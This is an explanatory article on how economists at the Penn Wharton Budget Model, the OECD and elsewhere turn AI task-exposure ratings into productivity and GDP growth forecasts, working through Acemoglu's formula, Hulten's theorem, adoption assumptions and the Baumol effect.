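# How budget offices and the OECD project AI's effect on economic growth

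## How does an estimate of exposure become a growth forecast?

Many economists who project AI's effect on economic growth start from a list of the tasks people do at work, with a rating of how much of each task AI could do. They use these ratings to estimate the share of work exposed to AI, then multiply that share by a few other numbers, chiefly how much AI saves on a task, to get a percentage gain in productivity.

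*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written by Arnon for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. *Miracle or Myth?*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress, discussed AI in 2024 without quantifying its effect, then included a small gain in its official projections in February 2026.

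The OECD's estimate is more optimistic than Penn Wharton's, even though 0.6 points a year looks smaller than 1.5 percent. Penn Wharton's 1.5 percent is a level effect, a one-time increase in the size of the economy. The OECD's figure is a growth effect, which adds percentage points to the yearly growth rate. If it lasted ten years, it would leave productivity roughly 2.5 to 6 percent higher.

Productivity also has two meanings. Labor productivity is output per hour or per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and its growth is the part of output growth that added labor and capital do not explain. If an accounting firm buys faster computers and its staff then file more tax returns, labor productivity has risen, but part of the gain comes from the added capital. Labor productivity usually rises more than TFP because firms that find a better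 way of working also buy equipment for it. The OECD's range for labor productivity, 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year, is therefore higher than its range for TFP.

Exposure is the share of tasks, jobs or wages for which AI could do the work or make it substantially faster. It measures what AI could do, so a law office can be highly exposed even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot.

### From tasks to a share of the economy

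The ratings behind the Penn Wharton estimate come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team at OpenAI, the research organization OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The team took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database that breaks about a thousand US occupations into tasks. They had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rate every task, and had people rate a set of broader work activities and some of the tasks.

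The main test in *GPTs are GPTs* is whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. In an earlier version of the paper, about 15 percent of tasks met this test with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent did when software that developers might build around the model was included. The gap is even wider in the 2024 version, published in *Science*, when it counts jobs instead of tasks: 1.8 percent of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by a model with a simple interface, and just over 46 percent with the added software. Even within one study, then, the estimate of exposure depends on whether it includes added software and whether it counts tasks or jobs.

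Growth forecasters mostly use a separate scale from the same project, which sorts tasks into five categories by how much of the task AI could complete at high quality. In Arnon's reading, T0 means none of it, T1 up to 50 percent, T2 from 50 to 90 percent, T3 from 90 to 99 percent, and T4 the whole task. But Arnon notes that the supplementary materials of Eloundou and colleagues do not clearly identify these boundaries. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) prints a T0-to-T4 prompt in which T3 means that AI could complete 80 to 100 percent of the task but human oversight is still needed, for example because of liability.

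A forecaster turns categories into a share of the economy by giving each category a number, averaging the numbers over the tasks in an occupation, and then averaging over occupations, weighting each by its total wages. An imaginary occupation might have four equally important tasks, rated T0, T2, T3 and T4. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, whose method Penn Wharton adapts, counts T3 as 0.75, T4 as 1 and everything below as zero. The occupation's exposure is then (0 + 0 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 44 percent. If its workers earn 2 percent of all wages, it adds just under 0.9 percentage points to national exposure. Wages stand in for the value of the work, so an hour of an engineer's time counts for more than an hour of a cashier's. Acemoglu then assumes that the exposed share of wages equals the exposed share of GDP.

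Acemoglu does this calculation for the whole US economy and gets an exposure of 20 percent. Penn Wharton also counts the T2 tasks and gets 40 percent from the same ratings.

On the halve-the-time scale, human raters and GPT-4 chose the same exposure label for about two tasks in three, and Eloundou and colleagues say that neither set of labels is the ground truth. Their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done. More fundamentally, Eloundou and colleagues question whether a job is a bundle of separate tasks, since some tasks have to wait for others and written descriptions leave out some of what makes a person competent. The 2026 paper provides some numerical support for this concern. When its researchers simulated the use of AI on a task step by step, instead of asking for an overall rating,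 they found lower exposure at the stricter thresholds because the simulation revealed bottlenecks that an overall rating misses.

The ratings are also out of date. The instructions to the 2023 raters described a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Models passed both limits long ago, so some errors in the ratings may understate exposure rather than overstate it.

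### Hulten's theorem

The standard method comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who showed in 1978 that a small cost saving in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the saving times that activity's share of GDP. If 5 percent of GDP is exposed and AI makes that work 10 percent cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.10 × 0.05, or half a percent.

Multiplying the two numbers may seem too obvious to need a theorem, but the theorem does real work, because it allows a forecaster to ignore everything else that happens. When one task gets cheaper, prices shift, and firms move workers and machines around. Acemoglu's derivation shows why these movements drop out. GDP is the sum of every task's output multiplied by its price. In a competitive economy at rest, an extra hour of work is already worth the same wherever a firm puts it, so moving a few hours from one task to another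 gains almost nothing. What remains is the direct improvement in each task, counted in proportion to the task's share of GDP:

change in TFP = sum over all tasks of (share of GDP × cost saving)

It makes no difference to this sum whether AI replaces the worker or helps the worker go faster. Only the saving counts.

The argument holds only if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant (doubling all inputs doubles output) and changes are small. If monopolies or other barriers already keep workers where they produce less than they could elsewhere, moving them affects total output, and the simple sum can be too high or too low. If the change is large, the shares shift as it happens. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out what the first approximation omits, including how easily buyers can substitute one product for another and how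 industries supply each other.

Baqaee and Farhi's most striking case is oil. Users could not easily replace it in the 1970s, so as it became scarce it took up a growing share of total spending, and each further loss of supply reduced output more than the last. They found that including such effects almost triples the estimated damage of the oil shocks to world output. Large improvements have the opposite effect. If AI makes drafting and bookkeeping very cheap while the work around them stays expensive, those tasks shrink as a share of spending, and further savings on them add less to output. At the level of whole industries, this is called the Baumol effect.

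None of this should matter much for a saving of 10 or 15 percent on a twentieth of the economy, but it starts to matter when forecasters use larger numbers in the same formula.

### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu splits each of Hulten's two terms in two. The share of GDP that AI affects is the exposed share times the part of it that is worth automating, since AI can be technically able to do a task and still cost more than the worker. The overall cost saving is the saving on labor times labor's share of cost, since a firm that halves its wage bill has not halved its rent. That gives

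TFP gain = GDP share of exposed tasks × share worth automating × labor cost savings × labor's share of cost in those tasks

The first input is the 20 percent from the task ratings. The second is 23 percent, which Acemoglu takes from an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that covers only computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of GDP, and no other step in the calculation reduces the final estimate as much.

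Labor cost savings come from two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to professionals doing short writing tasks, who finished about 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer service staff as they received an AI assistant, and found that they resolved queries about 14 percent faster on average. Acemoglu takes the mean, 27 percent. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries where the exposed tasks sit, so the overall saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent. Then

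0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

which is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.064 percentage points a year. These are the figures in the final published text. An early draft, which other economists quoted widely, used a labor share of 0.57 and reached about 0.7 percent.

A GDP forecast must add the effect of firms' investment to the TFP gain. If the capital stock grows in step with output, Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain is between 0.93 and 1.16 percent over the decade. If firms invest as heavily as in earlier waves of automation, the upper end rises to around 1.4 to 1.56 percent. But the extra investment comes out of consumption, so people are better off by less than that difference.

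Acemoglu tries several changes to the inputs. Adding a third experiment, in which programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8 percent faster, lifts the TFP gain to 0.89 percent. Raising the share worth automating to 30 percent has about the same effect. A third adjustment lowers the result. The experiments covered work with a clear measure of success, and Acemoglu doubts that the savings carry over to tasks like finding the cause of a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on context and often nobody confirms it. He assumes that 27 percent of exposed tasks are hard in this sense and that AI saves only 7 percent of labor costs on them, though he more or less admits that the 7 percent is a guess. Under these assumptions, the gain falls to 0.53 percent.

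Acemoglu regards 0.66 percent as a likely upper bound because reorganizing a firm around a new technology is slow and expensive, and few US businesses had invested in AI by 2019. This is reasonable for the savings the formula counts, but less convincing as a bound on AI's whole contribution. The calculation leaves out new kinds of work and faster scientific progress, and in Acemoglu's own model the gain from new tasks can exceed the savings on old ones. Acemoglu sets science aside because he considers large effects unlikely within ten years, a judgment the formula does not test.

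### The same formula with other inputs

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) keeps Acemoglu's formula but goes back to the literature for each input. It takes the labor share of 0.57 from the early draft and finds wide ranges for the other three inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, low | Aghion and Bunel, preferred | Aghion and Bunel, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
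| Share worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labor cost savings | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share of cost | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.064 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Their preferred case is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, which is 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's result. Exposure is three times as high, the share worth automating a little over twice as high, and the savings one and a half times as high. Multiplying these moderate differences together produces the roughly tenfold gap.

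The higher exposure figure comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who started from the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. The figure is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. Their figure of 50 percent for the share worth automating assumes that computing costs fall 22 percent a year, while Acemoglu's main case holds them constant for a decade. Aghion and Bunel seem to have the stronger argument on this point, even allowing for Acemoglu's reply that computing is only part of the cost of using AI. Their 40 percent saving is an average across all three experiments. For the customer service staff, it uses the gain of roughly 25 percent that the staff reached after some months with the tool, while Acemoglu uses the average gain of 14 percent.

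The main weakness of the preferred case is that it applies one saving to all exposed work. A definition of exposure that covers 60 percent of work must include many tasks that AI helps with only a little, but researchers measured the saving on writing, coding and customer queries. Aghion and Bunel also compare their estimate with the effects of earlier technologies. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it should add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, about 1.3 points. Their estimate is comparable to these figures, but the figures assume that AI will raise productivity as much as computers or electricity did, which is much of what the forecast is meant to find out.

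Time savings measured on newer models produce even higher forecasts. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8 percent fall in the time a task took. Projecting that trend forward gives an average productivity boost of 175 percent per task, which a version of Hulten's theorem converts into a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. With Acemoglu's other inputs, a 175 percent boost would yield a gain of less than 5 percent, so the 20 percent estimate must also depend on AI affecting a much larger share of the economy.

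It also means applying the theorem to changes much larger than the small ones it was made for. For a small improvement, the productivity boost and the cost saving are nearly the same number. For example, 5 percent more output per hour means about 4.8 percent less time per task. But a boost of 175 percent means 64 percent less time, so a forecaster who enters one figure where the formula calls for the other changes the answer almost threefold.

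## How does the Penn Wharton Budget Model reach 1.5 percent by 2035?

The Penn Wharton estimate comes from a short brief published in September 2025. In it, Arnon takes Acemoglu's formula, changes some of the inputs and multiplies the result by an adoption rate, which spreads the gain over several decades. The adoption rate is the share of the profitable tasks for which firms already use AI. Once it reaches 100 percent, the formula is the same as Acemoglu's.

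### Why exposure is twice Acemoglu's figure

Arnon gets 40 percent where Acemoglu got 20 because they turn the five categories into numbers differently.

| Category (how much of the task AI could do) | Original scores | Acemoglu | Penn Wharton, main | Penn Wharton, wider test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 (up to 50%) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| T2 (50 to 90%) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
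| T3 (90 to 99%) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| T4 (all) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exposed share | about 38% | 20% | 40% | 48% |

The T2 row matters most. Eloundou and colleagues gave T2 tasks a score of 0.5 to compare their ratings with other measures. By Arnon's account, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and left all of them out because the threshold was more than half. Arnon instead uses 70 percent, the midpoint of the range in the category's definition. Arnon also gives T3 a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.75. The imaginary occupation from the previous section, with one task each in T0, T2, T3 and T4, would be 66 percent exposed by this method instead of 44 percent.

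Arnon's reading of the scale seems better, but the original scores lead to almost the same total, so the exact weights make little difference as long as the middle categories get some weight. However, the way the weights are applied probably makes the estimate a little too low. The experiments that measure AI's savings mostly time a whole task, including the parts that people still do themselves. If the formula counts only 70 percent of a task and then applies a whole-task saving to that 70 percent, it discounts for the human part twice.

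Exposure varies widely between occupations. It is 75.5 percent in office and administrative support and 68.4 percent in business and finance, but only 8.9 percent in construction and 2.6 percent in the cleaning and upkeep of buildings and grounds. It rises with pay until about the 80th to 90th percentile of earnings, where AI could do around half the work, and then drops sharply for executives, athletes and medical specialists. AI could do all of the work in only about 1 percent of jobs. Kent Smetters, who directed the work, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that exposed jobs are not necessarily replaceable and may instead become more productive.

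### From exposure to a path for growth

Like Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating, which leaves 0.40 × 0.23, or just over 9 percent, of GDP. This share grows to around 15 percent over two decades, partly because exposed sectors such as software grow faster than the rest of the economy and partly because more tasks become profitable to automate. Labor cost savings start at 25 percent and rise to 40 percent over the coming decades.

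Arnon bases the timing on how workers adopted four older technologies: personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. Arnon aligns their adoption at work by the year each reached the mass market, such as 1981 for the IBM PC and 2007 for the iPhone, then estimates their shared pattern and extends it to 35 years after launch. For generative AI, the starting year is 2022, when ChatGPT was released. In the earlier cases, 40 to 50 percent of workers used the technology by the end of the first decade, and adoption then slowed. AI adoption started somewhat faster. Bick and colleagues found in a survey that 26.4 percent of US workers were using generative AI at work in the second half of 2024.

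The four curves measure different things, though. The computer and internet curves show the share of workers who used each technology. The cloud computing curve shows the share of employment in firms that used it. For smartphones, Arnon counts an industry as an adopter once 2 percent of its job advertisements mention them. The formula uses the share of profitable tasks done with AI, which none of these curves measures. An office worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user in the survey, but has barely begun to use AI for the tasks where it would save money. So even if the curve predicts the number of users well, the productivity gains could come later.

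With these inputs, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then falls to around 0.1 by the end of the 2030s as firms run out of new tasks to apply AI to. Drawing straight lines between these figures and adding up the years gives about 1.5 percent by 2035, with well over half of that coming after 2030. The level of TFP is nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. In the wider test, which also gives some weight to T1 tasks, the 2075 figure is 4.4 percent.

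In Arnon's model, AI permanently raises annual growth by just under 0.04 percentage points. This is because AI enlarges the sectors most exposed to it, which already had faster productivity growth, and so raises the average for the whole economy. The OECD finds that shifts between sectors have the opposite effect.

Arnon gives the same percentages for GDP as for TFP. In Acemoglu's estimates, AI raises GDP more than TFP because firms also add capital. If Acemoglu's ratio between the two held here, a 1.5 percent gain in TFP would mean a GDP gain of roughly 2.1 to 2.6 percent by 2035. The 1.5 percent figure for GDP may therefore be too low even if every other input is right.

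The brief also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by a total of $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, but it does not explain how Penn Wharton calculated this. Smetters called the estimate a "first pass" and said it was much smaller than some commentators had speculated, according to the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The figure depends heavily on the growth estimate, since GDP growth has by far the largest effect on projected deficits in the Brookings working paper *Can AI Restore Fiscal Sustainability in the US*.

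### Running the numbers again

Arnon does not give labor's share of cost in the exposed tasks. The sums below borrow Acemoglu's 53.5 percent, so they are illustrative and do not reproduce Penn Wharton's own calculation. With today's inputs and full adoption, the long-run gain is

0.40 × 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.535 = 0.0123

or about 1.2 percent. This is less than the 1.5 percent that Arnon projects for 2035, even though Arnon does not expect adoption to be almost complete until about 2040. So the headline figure already relies on AI improving, and on exposed work becoming a larger part of the economy, within the next ten years. The savings that researchers have measured so far would not be enough.

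With the later inputs, 15 percent of GDP and savings of 40 percent, the product is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.535, or 3.2 percent, which is between Arnon's figures for 2055 and 2075. The permanent boost from shifts between sectors could explain most of the remaining gap, since 0.04 points a year adds 0.8 percent over twenty years.

If every exposed task were worth automating, the gain would be 0.40 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.535, or 5.4 percent. Savings of 40 percent rather than 25 percent would raise it to 8.6 percent. Even if AI made labor free in all exposed tasks, the formula could give no more than 0.40 × 0.535, or about 21 percent, and Hulten's theorem is not reliable for changes nearly that large. Anyone who expects AI to double the size of the economy must therefore think that exposure will rise far above 40 percent, or that the main gains will come from something the formula does not count.

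### Where the 23 percent comes from

The projection excludes more than three-quarters of the exposed work because it would not be worth automating. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated the share worth automating for computer vision tasks, such as checking products for defects or reading medical scans. They found 420 such tasks in O\*NET and asked people familiar with each job how accurate the work had to be. They then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost to build and run, and compared this with the wages it would save.

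Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save around $14,000 a year. In the main version of their model, the engineering alone costs $1.765 million at the start and about $243,000 a year after that, so the bakery would leave the checking to its bakers. Across US businesses outside farming, they found that automation would save money on tasks that account for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks.

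The price of computing has little effect on this share in this model because most firms do not have enough of any one task to justify a project of their own. When Svanberg and colleagues varied one cost at a time, the share never rose above 33 percent. It reached only 49 percent when they assumed free data, free computing and just a small engineering team.

Sharing a system makes a much larger difference. If a single system did each task for the whole economy, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 88 percent of vision wages. Assuming today's savings and full adoption, the result of the Penn Wharton calculation would rise from 1.2 percent to 2.6 percent using the 49 percent figure, and to 4.7 percent using the 88 percent figure.

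*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast. The research team overlaps with the earlier one. The study again covered only vision tasks, but its model let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. When each firm had to build its own system, it paid to automate only 10.8 percent of the labor cost of vision tasks, and over 99.99 percent of firms automated nothing. When firms in the same industry group shared a system, it paid to automate 96.7 percent of that labor cost.

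For much office work, a language model is surely closer to a system that many firms share than to one that each firm builds, since the same model drafts letters for thousands of firms and none of them had to train it. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that language carries over between settings much better than vision does, and that firms often have plenty of text to adapt a model with. The survey figure of 26.4 percent of workers also supports this view, because AI could hardly have reached that many people within about two years of ChatGPT's launch if every employer had needed a million-dollar project first.

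The lower figure can also be defended. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* argues that computer vision is a reasonable guide to language models because adapting AI to each business is what makes it expensive. A general chatbot can write a polite reply to a customer, but it cannot check the customer's order until someone connects it to the company's records and makes sure it handles them correctly. Svanberg and colleagues also doubt that many firms would move to shared systems quickly, because selling to firms takes time and some will not want to release their data.

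The 23 percent figure is therefore probably too low for writing, summarizing and other work that a general model can do without adaptation, but it may be about right for work tied to a firm's own systems. Svanberg and colleagues left the question of how much language work needs no adaptation to later research. The answer could change Penn Wharton's estimate by a factor of three or more.

The model's inputs also cover different uses of AI. Svanberg and colleagues asked when it pays to replace a person on a task, and deliberately excluded tools that help the person do it. Most of the studies behind the 25 percent saving tested such tools. A coding assistant, for example, can be worth buying even if it is less accurate than the programmer who uses it.

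### Would newer ratings raise exposure?

Eloundou and colleagues collected their ratings when the public version of ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 models, the generation before GPT-4. New ratings from November 2026 show something more complicated than a large rise in exposure since then.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven openly available models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. They described to the models a current AI system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They used the halve-the-time scale instead of T0 to T4, so their results cannot be used directly in Penn Wharton's formula. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had in 2023. However, GPT-4 had put 41.4 percent of tasks in the groups that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images,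 and the newer models put 12 to 24 percent there.

Whether exposure has risen depends on how much these tasks count. Mouchel and colleagues used both their own raw ratings and ratings adjusted to fit how people use the AI model Claude to count the workers in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks needing added software or vision | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, raw | 2026 ratings, adjusted |
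|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million workers | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Penn Wharton weights jobs by their wages, so the ratings of well-paid work matter most. Among the best-paid fifth of workers, average exposure hardly changed in the raw ratings, from 0.498 to 0.493, though it fell to 0.418 in the adjusted ones. This suggests that a similar update might not change the 40 percent figure much, even though the ratings of some occupations changed greatly. In the adjusted ratings, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

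*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less reassuring study by Yin and colleagues, in which three newer models applied the original 2023 instructions and their average exposure estimates differed by up to a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work. The formula multiplies exposure by its other terms, so a 3.6-fold difference in exposure would change the projected gain by the same factor.

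In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi found that more than 20 percent of even a single model's labels changed when they adjusted only the setting that controls how random its answers are. They argue that researchers should redo exposure ratings regularly as AI changes. That would help, but the disagreement between models suggests that new ratings would still have a wide margin of error.

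### The savings studies

Arnon bases the 25 percent saving on seven studies, for which Penn Wharton lists results from about 10 to 55 percent. They include the three experiments that Acemoglu considers. In another study, software developers using GitHub Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks, and in another, management consultants using GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster.

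The other two studies measured hiring and retention, not cost savings. Wiles and colleagues found that job seekers who had algorithmic help with their resumes were 8 percent more likely to be hired. Jabarian and Henkel found that when an AI voice agent conducted job interviews, 17 percent more applicants started the job and 18 percent more stayed. An applicant's 8 percent better chance of being hired does not cut the employer's wage bill by 8 percent. Leaving both studies out raises the average to around 30 percent, so including them does not make the estimate too optimistic.

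The age of the tools is a larger concern. The writers in Noy and Zhang's study used ChatGPT-3.5, and the coding studies tested an assistant that suggested lines of code as the programmer worked. Current AI agents can take on a whole programming job and run the tests. Arnon allows savings to grow to 40 percent, but only over decades. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found that task times fell by 8 percent a year. If that continued, a saving of 25 percent would become 40 percent in less than three years.

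Still, 40 percent may be too high for the whole economy today. Acemoglu's doubt about harder tasks still applies, and people in an experiment do not have to fit the result into the rest of a company's work. Even with much better models, savings on the average exposed task could be well below those in the experiments. Arnon's slow increase is reasonable if these obstacles last, but the brief gives no evidence on how long they will.

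### What the formula leaves out

Arnon says the projection does not cover changes in product quality, new products and tasks, or AI's effect on innovation. It includes only generative AI, such as language models, so any growth from progress in robotics would be additional.

The estimate omits changes in quality, so it could be too low or too high. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, writers who used ChatGPT worked faster and produced work that was 18 percent better, but the formula doesn't count the improvement in quality. It would also miss the damage if firms used AI to produce cheaper and worse work. The estimate omits new tasks too, because it starts from a list of what people already do. A service that nobody offers today because it would take too many hours of expert time has no wages in the data, so the estimate doesn't include any gain from making it affordable.

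Innovation is probably the most serious omission. AI's savings on existing tasks stop growing once firms have adopted it everywhere, which is why Arnon's growth boost fades after 2032. Faster research could keep producing new methods and products for as long as it lasted. If it added 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, productivity would be about 1 percent higher after ten years, two-thirds of Penn Wharton's estimate for 2035. Arnon allows that AI's effect on innovation could also be negative. New discoveries often take years to reach ordinary businesses, so the omission may not matter much for 2035. It matters far more for 2075, and the 3.7 percent estimate for that year is better read as the gain from doing existing work more cheaply than as a forecast of AI's full effect.

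Arnon wrote that Penn Wharton would update the projections as more evidence came in, but it does not appear to have published a new estimate since. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, still cited the September 2025 brief in June 2026.

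## Why are the OECD's estimates larger, and why do they differ between countries?

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the OECD, published *Miracle or Myth?* in November 2024 with estimates for the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, June 2025) extends the method to the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies. Both are working papers that give their authors' views, not official OECD forecasts.

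The economists first estimate a gain for each sector of the economy, then use a model of how sectors trade with each other to add the gains up. The gain for a sector over ten years is

productivity gain on a task × share of the sector's tasks that are exposed × adoption rate

They set the gain on a task at 30 percent, based on experiments like those Penn Wharton used, and take exposure from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In finance and other knowledge-intensive services, Filippucci and colleagues put exposure at about 50 percent for the language models of 2023 alone and about 80 percent with added software. The adoption rate is the share of firms using AI after ten years. The 2024 paper tries 23 and 40 percent, informed by how quickly US firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. For a sector like finance, low adoption of the 2023 models alone gives

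0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 3.5 percent

and high adoption with added software gives

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 9.6 percent

In construction, where only about 10 to 30 percent of tasks are exposed, the same sums give 0.7 and 3.6 percent.

### Why the total is larger than Penn Wharton's

The main estimates in the 2024 paper are about 2.5 to 6 percent over ten years. Dividing these totals by the other inputs implies that roughly 36 percent of the economy must be exposed to AI in the low case and 50 percent in the high case. These shares include any extra gain from trade between sectors.

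| | Penn Wharton, today's inputs and full adoption | OECD, low case | OECD, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 40% | about 36% | about 50% |
| Share worth automating, or adoption rate | 23% | 23% | 40% |
| Saving or gain on a task | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Labor's share of cost | 0.535 (Acemoglu's figure) | not applied | not applied |
| Gain in TFP | 1.2% | 2.5% | 6% |

The OECD's low case is about twice Penn Wharton's figure, and nearly all of the difference comes from labor's share of cost. Acemoglu counts only the saving on wages, but Filippucci and colleagues treat the whole time saving as a gain in TFP, since someone who finishes a task sooner also frees up the desk and the computer. Their approach is reasonable for office work over ten years, because a growing firm can use the freed space and equipment. It is less convincing for costs that don't depend on how long anyone works,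 such as a warehouse full of stock. The right figure is probably between those the two approaches produce.

The 23 percent also does not mean the same thing in every calculation. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton use it as the share of exposed tasks worth automating, which Penn Wharton then multiplies by an adoption curve. The OECD economists use only one number, the share of firms that adopt AI, so they assume that a firm with AI uses it for all its exposed tasks, including those that Svanberg and colleagues would consider too expensive to automate.

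The 30 percent gain may be too low. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, which accompanies a later version of the paper, reports an average gain of 37 percent across seven studies, or 31 percent without the coding studies. Some of these studies measure time saved and others measure extra output, and a 40 percent time saving allows 67 percent more output per hour. Converting all the results to extra output raises the average without coding to 41 percent. Using that figure instead of 30 percent would increase every estimate by more than a third. However, the average includes a figure for management consultants that measures how much better their answers were, not how much faster they worked.

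### Adding up the sectors

A gain in one sector also helps the sectors that buy from it. Suppose an economy has only two firms, and a furniture maker buys $40 of design work from the other and sells $100 of furniture to households, so GDP is $100. If AI lets both firms produce the same output with 5 percent fewer inputs, the design work costs $2 less and the furniture maker saves roughly another $5. The total saving is about 7 percent of GDP, although each firm cut its inputs by only 5 percent.

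This extra gain is real, but its size depends on whether AI saves on bought-in goods and services, such as timber, as well as on labour. The equations presented with *Miracle or Myth?* apply the productivity term to a sector's whole output, including the part that comes from these inputs, but the experiments measured only people doing tasks. Unless the sector gains are adjusted for this, the total will be somewhat too high.

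The 2024 paper combines these inputs into five scenarios.

| Scenario | Gain on a task | Exposure | Adoption | Can buyers, workers and capital adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 30% | 2023 models alone | 23% | Yes |
| 2. High adoption | 30% | With added software | 40% | Yes |
| 3. Uneven gains | 30% | With added software | Uneven, same average as 2 | Hardly |
| 4. Very large, concentrated gains | 100% in the three most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | 2023 models alone | 40% | Hardly |
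| 5. AI with robotics | 30% | With added software, plus physical tasks | 40% | Hardly |

The main estimates come from the first three scenarios. The low-adoption scenario adds 0.25 percentage points a year to TFP growth, the high-adoption scenario adds 0.6, and the uneven scenario falls in between. Labor productivity growth rises by 0.4 to 0.9 points across the same scenarios. Including robotics raises the estimates further because it extends the gains to sectors like farming and construction, which language models barely affect.

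The economists have since raised their upper estimate. In spring 2025, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gave a US range of 0.3 to 0.7 points of TFP growth a year. The abstract of a conference version for the American Economic Association gives 0.3 to 0.9 points (reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?*). The version published in May 2026, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and gives a gain of up to 0.9 points.

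Faster assumed adoption probably explains most of the increase. The G7 paper added a scenario in which AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and reaches about 60 percent of firms in the leading countries. Using 60 percent in the earlier calculation gives 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 9 percent over ten years, which is 0.9 percentage points a year.

### The Baumol effect

In a hypothetical economy, 50 accountants each serve one client a day and 50 nurses each care for one patient a day. AI then doubles the number of clients an accountant can serve, while nursing stays the same.

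Suppose first that people want accounting and nursing in strictly equal amounts. If nobody can change jobs, the accountants can serve 100 clients, but the nurses can still care for only 50 patients. Nobody wants the extra accounting, its price collapses, and the country is no better off. If accountants can retrain as nurses, about 33 accountants and 67 nurses can serve 67 clients and 67 patients, a third more of each than before. Accounting then makes up a third of the economy instead of half.

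Usually people are more flexible than this and buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that when accounting becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to nursing, people buy about 2 percent more of it relative to nursing. Putting the example into the simplified model in the economists' appendix gives these results:

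| Elasticity of substitution | Accounting's share of spending, if workers can move | Productivity gain, if workers can move | Productivity gain, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 46% |

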